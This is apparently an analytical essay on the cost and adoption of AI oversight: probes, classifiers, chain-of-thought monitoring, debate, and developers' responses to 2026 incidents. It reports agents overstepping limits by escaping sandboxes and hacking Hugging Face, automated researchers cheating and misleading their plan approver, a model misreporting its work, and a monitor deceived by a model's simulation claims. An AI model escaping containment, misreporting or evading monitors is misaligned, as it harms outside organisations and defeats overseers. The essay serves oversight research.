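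Difficult cases make the problem worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a test in which a language model decided which of 125 actions by AI agents to pass to a person. Many were ambiguous, and the model could avoid missing a dangerous action only by passing on almost everything. Three simulated reviewers then labelled the same actions, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Real reviewers might agree more often, but a developer can't assume that a person will be able to resolve a flag in ten minutes.

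### Reading the model's internal state

Activation probes eliminate most of the computing cost. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns each token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

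Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The model already computes $x$ to answer the user, so the only extra work is the sum. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

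In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the probes used activations from a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B, a model that Meta released for anyone to run. On conversations from six other sources, the probes did about as well as separate monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the computation.

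With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary conversations raised an alarm, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught only 55%. In the example above, a 1% rate of false alarms would mean about 10,000 flags and $100,000 of review a day. A probe can also pick out uncertain cases for a monitor that uses more computing power to read. McKenzie and colleagues found that this combination gave better results than either part alone for the same amount of computing.

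At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Existing designs did badly on long prompts. To see why, suppose a probe averages its scores over a prompt of 10,000 tokens, 50 of which ask for something harmful. Those 50 have only 0.5% of the weight, so they hardly affect the average. One of the new designs avoids this problem by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

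The best of these probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe decided the clear cases and sent the rest to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. Google has since deployed probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who keep adapting their prompts.

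### Anthropic's classifiers before and after

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check what users send and another to check what the model writes. The company trained both on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and harmful content. The system added 23% to the computing cost and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, write that this "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

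Their own version works in two stages. A probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a fraction $f$ of exchanges reach the second stage, the average cost is

$$c_1 + f \, c_2$$

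An intermediate version used a small language model as its first stage. This cost about a third as much as the second stage and sent on 10% of exchanges, so the average was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the cost of running the larger classifier on everything. The probe costs almost nothing and sends on 5.5%, which brings the average down to about 0.055, or an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold saving. Their figures for the successive designs are:

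| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the 2025 design added 23% to the cost of running the model, the new one should add less than 1%. It also did better in security tests than any of the other designs. It refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.073% for the old design when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. On a million requests, that is a drop from 730 refusals to 500. Cunningham and colleagues instead compare the new rate with the old design's original 0.38%, or 3,800 refusals per million, which makes the improvement look larger.

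They write that the new system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its refusal rate comes from a month-long trial in which it scored live traffic without blocking any. Anthropic had already put an earlier, more expensive version on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons, and its own policy called for stronger safeguards in that case. The later savings therefore don't explain why Anthropic started using such classifiers, though they probably made the protection easier to keep and to extend to other models.

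The classifiers at both companies guard against misuse. An expert can easily recognise a request for help with a nerve agent, but there are millions of requests to check. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily judge, where an expert might be unsure about even a single case. The success of cheap classifiers therefore shows that developers will pay for safety when the price is low and the danger is clear, but not that they would use a scalable oversight method such as debate if it cost as little.

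### The monitorability tax

Chain-of-thought monitoring relies on reasoning that the monitored model generates, and a cheaper monitor doesn't reduce the cost of generating it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports tests of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, such as cheating on a task, from what it can read. Monitors that read the reasoning usually did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and they did better still when the reasoning was longer.

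A developer can therefore choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons for longer and is nearly as capable. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing in total. OpenAI calls the extra computing, or the small loss of ability, a "monitorability tax."

Suppose that the large model solves 70% of a set of problems with 1,000 tokens of reasoning each. The smaller one costs a quarter as much per token and solves 69% with 6,000 tokens. Taking the large model's price per token as one unit, the large model costs 1,000 units per problem and the smaller one costs

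$$6{,}000 \times 0.25 = 1{,}500 \text{ units}$$

The tax is then 50% more computing and one percentage point of ability, and in return the monitor gets six times as much text to read. (These numbers are invented.) OpenAI found in its experiments that the loss of ability was small, but it trained each model only once, tested ability only in mathematics, science and coding, and did not count the longer wait for an answer. It wrote that developers might one day have to accept the tax, but did not say that it had started doing so.

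The term also covers the gains that developers give up during training if they want a model's reasoning to stay informative. They have to avoid rewarding the model for reasoning that looks good, even though such rewards can improve its behaviour at first.

A cheaper option would be to question a model only after a task has been flagged as suspicious. OpenAI found that monitoring became more accurate when it asked a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and read the model's reasoning about them. This still depends on the model's reasoning being informative, and some newer models have become harder to monitor.

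### What a debate costs

Debates between AI systems can be cheap to judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two debaters each had three turns of up to 100 words, so a person read at most 600 words, which takes about two and a half minutes. If a developer wanted 10,000 verdicts to train a model and paid expert judges $150 an hour, the reading would cost about $62,500. At ten minutes per debate, it would cost $250,000, which is still small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

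Harder questions need longer debates, but the judge may not have to read much more. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks both for the value halfway through. If they agree, the dispute is about the second half, and if they don't, it is about the first half. After 20 questions only one step is left, which the judge can check directly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) introduces a measure of this effort, the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and concludes that complex tasks can require very few. These results are about idealised judges. A person might need an hour to settle the remaining step, and many real disputes don't divide so neatly.

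The amount of computing a debate needs depends on how many speeches the models make. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. A full debate takes seven pieces of model output: an answer, the critic's initial position, two speeches from each side and a verdict. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge. An answer, one critique and a verdict provided most of the benefit with three outputs instead of seven.

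### Does debate work well enough?

Evidence for debate improved in 2026 with *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, an AI judge supplies the reward during training, and the model often learns to trick the judge into giving it high marks. The paper reports that adding an opponent reduces this. Accuracy eventually collapsed without an opponent, but with debate it reached a higher peak and stayed there for many more training steps. That is useful because a developer who lacks correct answers can't tell when to stop training before the collapse.

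Other results are mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism, for example by working through an input on which the code would fail. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

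Carro and colleagues tested debates on scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. Human judges answered 41.3% of the questions correctly before the debates and 57.6% after. They started below 50% partly because about half of them held a false belief about the general topic. Hearing a single model argue for one answer did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, possibly by chance. People, the most expensive judges, benefited most, but even their final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

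No major developer appears to have said that it uses debate to train or check the models it sells. A better explanation than price is that nobody has shown that debate works on the tasks for which developers would need it. A few hundred thousand dollars would buy a large trial with human judges, and one critique per answer costs less than many developers already spend on long reasoning.

The experiments at Google DeepMind and those by Elasky and colleagues used problems with known answers so that the researchers could measure accuracy. But a developer that knows the answers can train on them directly, and at Google DeepMind debate levelled off below the accuracy of direct training. Debate would be most valuable for questions without known answers, such as whether a research plan is sound or whether a large program is safe to maintain. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in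 RLAIF*, the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without verifiable answers. Free certificates, by comparison, gave sites a protection that engineers already knew would work.

Arguably, the evidence is missing partly because it is expensive to gather. To test debate on such questions, researchers would need experts to spend days establishing the right answer to each, and would then have to run enough debates to detect a modest improvement. If research became much cheaper, developers might soon find out whether debate is worth using.

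### Alignment research at four dollars an hour

Some alignment research has already become much cheaper. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes automated researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8. Each costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid human researchers. Chen and Kirchner did the work at Anthropic, so the company had an interest in the result.

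The automated researchers worked in groups of five on one of ten problems at a time, such as deception or agreeing with whatever the user believes. Each read earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model, and the five could read one another's results. The best methods reduced all ten problems, both on the tests the automated researchers were trying to improve and on one they had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models.

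For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of these problems. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At the rates above, eight hours of a person's time cost $1,200. Five automated researchers working for the full 48 hours cost

$$5 \times 48 \times \$4 = \$960$$

plus the hardware for training. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The automated researchers tried roughly 150 methods per problem, and the best of 150 noisy scores will tend to be too high.

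The team also had a somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated test for all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This is close to the situation weak-to-strong training is meant for. But the model being trained was only slightly stronger than Sonnet 5, and the score covers only the ten problems Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

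The savings apply to problems on which researchers can already measure progress. An automated researcher needs a score that it can try to raise, and Chen and colleagues contrast their task with scalable oversight, where no such score exists. These systems therefore can't yet reliably do research such as making debate work better on unverifiable questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that using them for such research could make matters worse, because developers may become confident in an unsafe model if neither people nor AI systems notice a systematic error in the work. In that case, cheaper research would produce more misleading results.

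Even the measurable problems needed oversight. A monitor read the full record of all 1,601 attempts, including the chains of thought, and found cheating in 39 of them. In most of these, the automated researcher had resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Chain-of-thought monitoring is already routine in work like this, and developers have expanded their monitoring since the incidents of 2026. It costs little compared with the research, and the scores would be less reliable without it.

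### When competitors don't pay

Competition can keep a company from adopting an oversight measure it could easily afford. Suppose an oversight test costs $1 million and delays a new model by four weeks, and the model would bring in an extra $20 million a week. The delay would cost $80 million, so making the test free would hardly change the decision. If a competitor releases its own model in the meantime, the company may also lose customers for good.

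Anthropic made a similar argument when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on when its models need stronger safeguards. Since 2023, the policy had included a promise to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. In place of the old promise, it committed to publishing safety plans and reports on the risks of its models.

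This reasoning may be correct even though any developer could use it to excuse itself and it suits Anthropic's commercial interests. If a pause by one company only lets a less careful one take the lead, the company that pauses gives up a great deal and may not make anyone safer.

But a pause is about the most expensive safety measure, so the change is weak evidence about whether developers would use a monitor that adds 1% to the computing bill. Despite competition, Google and Anthropic both run classifiers that sometimes turn away legitimate customers.

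The monitorability tax is a harder case. A developer that spends 50% more on computing to keep its model's reasoning informative has to charge more or earn less, while its customers get answers no better than a competitor's. Each developer might be willing to pay the tax if the others did too, but not alone.

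## Have AI incidents brought oversight into use?

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it watches. No law required this monitoring, and OpenAI did not know whether its competitors would do the same. One of its two stated reasons was an incident in July, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best evidence so far that an incident can lead a developer to devote more computing to oversight. But OpenAI expanded chain-of-thought monitoring, which it already used, and no developer is known to have deployed debate or a similar method because of an incident.

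### Three incidents

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. To see their full ability, it had switched off safeguards that the customer versions have. It ran the tests in sandboxes meant to have no internet access, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July while looking for ways to pass the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible.

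Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents were therefore nearly 50 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models attacked real organisations while attempting security exercises built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

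The incident of 20 September looks minor beside these. During a training task, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited this pause as a choice that had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

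### What each company did

The responses to these incidents, as the companies describe them, fall into five groups:

| Response | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halts | Two weeks without some training, longer for the largest run, and a wider pause in September | Security evaluations stopped and restarted, and some training paused for several weeks |
| Containment | Stronger sandboxes, and no live internet access during frontier training | Stronger sandboxes, and rules for outside testers |
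| Monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for all training and evaluation of its strongest models with tools | A classifier that blocks escape attempts, and wider checks on internal use of agents |
| Outside evaluation | A review of seven days in July | An investigation of at least eight weeks |
| Scalable oversight proper | None known | None known |

The halts were the most visible response, but most of them ended within weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. RL is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI held back its largest RL run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused only the RL tasks it considered riskier. Its security evaluations and most of its RL had resumed by 31 August, according to its *Improving our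 alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Similar scares therefore led to quite different halts. Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

Containment is closer to ordinary computer security than to oversight, because a sandbox limits what a model can reach but doesn't check what the model does. Containment still affects how much oversight a developer needs. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

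The row for scalable oversight depends on how broadly the term is defined. OpenAI now has AI systems that read long records of an agent's activity, which no person could read in full. It is also expanding its use of automated graders that score how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. But these systems mostly look for things a person would recognise on reading the relevant part of the record, such as an agent using somebody else's password. Neither company describes its new systems as a way to judge work that people can't assess, which is the purpose of debate.

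### Monitoring with a different default

Before July, OpenAI ran chain-of-thought monitors on many of its RL runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the breach. It now requires them for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

Like Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the new system starts with probes and sends suspicious cases to a check that uses more computing power. In OpenAI's system, automated investigators do this second check by examining the agent's reasoning, its actions and the sequence of events. The most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

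That last rule may matter as much as the monitors. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Staff traced it to agents in a security evaluation that were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Under the new rule, they would have needed a good reason to let it continue.

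OpenAI says that if its current monitors had been running in July, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but the company tested this after studying the incident and improving its monitors' ability to detect that kind of behaviour. Someone would also have had to act on the alert for it to help.

OpenAI's response in September is some evidence that people would now act. In June, staff let an evaluation continue even though agents were already probing the network. Three months later, OpenAI stopped work on the most capable models because one agent had sent a query to a chatbot. The second event doesn't look more serious than the first, so OpenAI had probably become much more willing to stop work.

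Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape from a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It modified the classifier for use in training so that models would not learn to evade it. In the spring, Anthropic had already discovered another version of this problem, when a fraction of its training runs were found to have accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning.

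### One company's incident, another's search

OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three incidents it announced on 30 July. This first search covered about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across transcripts that the search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January.

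Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed the January breach for about seven months, although the record of it was available. Anthropic might not have searched if OpenAI had kept quiet.

The second investigation also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic now thinks that the models dismissed considerable evidence that the internet was real, and that it should not have made strong claims about their beliefs based on their written reasoning. This is a problem for chain-of-thought monitoring, which relies on that reasoning.

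### Earlier warnings

Several smaller warnings had not led to any of this. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The 27 June alert followed. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI repaired the service, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its security evaluations on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day.

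Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. If so, part of the obstacle was that the news hadn't reached people who could stop the work. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must be told and who can halt a run.

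A private warning was sometimes enough to make a developer add oversight. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, describes a model built for long tasks that behaved in unexpected ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions before restoring access to some employees. Nobody outside the company had been harmed. This shows that a developer can learn from a minor failure, but also that OpenAI was already extending its monitoring before the breach became a public embarrassment.

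### What was already under way

The strongest argument against crediting the incidents is that much of the response began before they happened. OpenAI acknowledges that many of the alignment methods it now applies more widely "were in development well before the incident". Anthropic's largest reallocation of staff came in early April, before the July incidents, when it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It did so because its models had become valuable enough to attract skilled attackers and its own use of AI agents was growing quickly. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* nevertheless reported the transfer among the changes the company was making after the incidents.

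Anthropic had also tightened its training months before. In February it discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs that the model was learning to exploit flaws in its scoring. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, such as being impossible to complete or easy to cheat on. Anthropic suspects this work prevented worse incidents, but only the company can check that.

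OpenAI's response had a second cause. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, the model it was preparing to release, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability under rules it had written in advance. This conclusion led OpenAI to extend compulsory monitoring beyond training and evaluation to everything Astra did with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had no part in the breach.

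There is good evidence for a narrower effect. Within weeks of the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both began to close a gap in their monitoring that neither had begun to close before. Both companies had monitoring before July, but it did not fully cover evaluations. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations in question. Anthropic writes that its earlier work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all"; it usually checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The gap is understandable, because measuring a model's full ability requires removing some of its safeguards, but it was also dangerous, because these tests encouraged models to break into systems.

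### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe.

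OpenAI's decision to hold back the model may not have been a consequence of the incidents. The company said it was separate from the September training pause, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, presented it as a normal product decision. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back a model that misreports its own work. Still, the July breach had led OpenAI to make respect for limits a larger part of its testing. One new test gave models the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of trials, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

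A perfect score on a test modelled on the last incident may be weak evidence that a model will avoid the next one. On 9 September OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the published safety assessment of the model, to add that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability" in other settings. GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results came less than three weeks later.

### Outside evaluators

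Most public information about these responses comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI did bring in METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, and the two groups published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warnings in May and June and the days after the breach when agents were still active inside OpenAI.

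Anthropic agreed to broader terms with METR. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

Some people at the companies wanted to go further. By the end of August, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for more coordination over the speed of AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay making a similar argument and committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to match this commitment at OpenAI. An embedded evaluator would have roughly the same access as an employee and could look into matters that the company had not thought to mention or did not want to discuss.

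Little is public about what followed. By late November, Anthropic had let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports the researchers' estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The visit gave the public a useful finding, but it was a single review, and the pledge had implied a permanent presence. OpenAI's account of its safeguards in November describes safety reviews at each stage, supervised by its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board.

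Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that legislation is the only way to get widespread compliance.

### Safety cases

On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more demanding form of self-checking. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. OpenAI's proposal would apply the idea earlier, by requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier RL run. The earlier timing makes sense after the July breach, since OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

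A simple safety case might start from the claim that a training run will not lead to agents entering other people's systems. Three further claims could support it:

- The agents can't reach the internet. The evidence might be weeks of failed attempts by other models to escape from the same sandbox.
- If an agent did get out, the monitors would notice. Here the developer could plant imitation escapes and count how many the monitors caught.
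- Someone would stop the run in time, as shown by unannounced drills.

Had anyone written this down for the July evaluation, the second claim would have failed at once, because the chain-of-thought monitors weren't running.

The calculation behind such an argument is harder than it looks. Suppose that containment fails in one run in 100 and that monitors miss one escape in 20. If the failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in

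$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$$

of runs, or one in 2,000. But a model that is clever enough to get past an unfamiliar sandbox may also be better than average at avoiding notice. If monitors miss half of the escapes by such models, the figure is one in 200. The developer would have to estimate this for a model more capable than any it has tested before.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced. Either OpenAI moved quickly or it started with a much less demanding version, and outsiders would have to read the documents to find out.

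### Four months later

Alarm can fade once an incident leaves the news. Anthropic had already withdrawn one voluntary promise, its commitment to pause, in February. Monitoring that makes up 20% of a large computing bill also gives managers a reason to reconsider every quarter whether they need all of it.

By November, though, OpenAI's monitoring had grown to cover all internal deployments in which models use tools and most external ones. The company had also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. Measures like these may last longer than a pause because they become part of the systems researchers use every day and stay until somebody decides to remove them, whereas a pause ends unless somebody extends it.

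On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay. That could be literally true even if the summer's events made the decision easier to defend to staff and investors. The delay could also be a sign that Anthropic acts on what it expects its models to be able to do, as it did in April. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, so it set Anthropic's work back by somewhat less than six weeks.

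Four months is too short to tell whether the changes will last. Research on disasters and public policy suggests what to look for, although it concerns governments and doesn't cover AI. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem, realises what solving it would require, and gradually loses interest. The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), and found that these events changed policy more when an organised group of experts already had proposals to promote. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for instance, the US Congress passed a strict law within 18 months, but its members had been arguing over versions of it since the 1970s.

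If AI developers behave similarly, an incident will mostly speed up the use of whatever oversight methods are ready. That matches what happened in 2026. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors running on thousands of employees' tasks or on large training runs, and could extend them to evaluations in about a month. Nobody had a version of debate that an engineer could have used in July to decide whether to stop an evaluation.

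### When the monitor believes the model

Monitoring is the method most ready for use, but Anthropic's own tests show where it falls short. Anthropic checked whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The new offline monitors, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, caught two of the three incidents but missed the one Anthropic considers most worrying, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that no real harm was taking place.

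OpenAI has reported that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. On 30 November it proposed requiring developers to show, before a model's abilities pass an agreed limit, that they can still monitor it.

The Mythos 5 transcript is also a case that might suit debate. A judge who reads only the model's side sees many reasons to think that the internet is simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the same model the individual results from the transcript without the earlier reasoning, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. An opponent trained to argue for that conclusion could have pointed the monitor to the same evidence. Nobody knows whether this would work reliably, and the judges in earlier experiments didn't always check what a critic told them. Anthropic has so far said only that it is trying to make its offline monitors harder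 to mislead.

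## Where the comparison with AI oversight holds and where it fails

The comparison with AI oversight is an inference from the histories of HTTPS and memory-safe languages. It works best for chain-of-thought monitoring, which a few developers already use and could extend much faster than millions of site owners installed certificates. It works badly for overseeing models more capable than their judges, because nobody has shown that any technique is reliable there, and people outside a company can't see whether it uses one. Several new laws and agreements bring in outside auditors, but none requires a particular oversight technique.

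### Six conditions

| Condition | HTTPS | Memory-safe languages | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the technique ready? | Yes, years before most sites used it | For browsers and operating systems, only once Rust was stable | Monitoring partly, debate no |
| Can outsiders see whether it is in use? | Yes, on every connection | Only if they can read the code | Only if the developer lets them in |
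| Can one party adopt it alone? | Yes, once browsers accept its certificate | Yes, one component at a time | Yes, but competitors may gain by doing without |
| Who suffers without it? | Mostly the site's visitors | Users, and the maker that has to issue fixes | Customers, outsiders and the developer |
| How many have to act? | Millions of sites, or a few thousand hosts | Thousands of companies and volunteer projects | A handful of leading developers, or many more if small models count |
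| Does it keep working as the protected system changes? | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |

A developer can monitor its models' reasoning without waiting for anyone else, whereas DANE was of little use to a website until browsers supported it. But a developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable may lose out to competitors that don't, a risk that websites didn't face when they adopted HTTPS before their competitors.

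OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design in which the model passes the text through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. This lets more of the model's reasoning happen in numbers that nobody can read. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the design and extending it until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. So a developer can start monitoring its models' reasoning alone, but may need its competitors' agreement to keep that monitoring useful.

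### Guarantees and test scores

By the time Let's Encrypt opened, engineers knew quite precisely what HTTPS protected. To read a connection by guessing its 128-bit key, an attacker who tested a billion billion keys a second would need

$$\frac{2^{128}}{10^{18}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{20} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 11 trillion years to try them all. This assumes that there is no shortcut, which nobody has proved, and it doesn't help if the software has a flaw like Heartbleed. But the claim is definite, and many cryptographers have tried to refute it. Rust's guarantee is similar. In 2018 Ralf Jung and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that the ownership and borrowing rules keep a simplified version of the language memory-safe.

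An AI monitor has only a test score. Suppose that a developer plants 300 imitation escapes in its records and the monitor catches all of them. If the monitor really missed one escape in 100, the chance of such a perfect result would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

so the true rate of misses is probably below 1%. That would be reassuring if real escapes looked like the planted ones. But people designed the planted ones, so they contain only tricks that people thought of. When a model is more capable than its judges, they may not be able to write the test at all. Debate does have mathematical proofs behind it, but they are about idealised judges.

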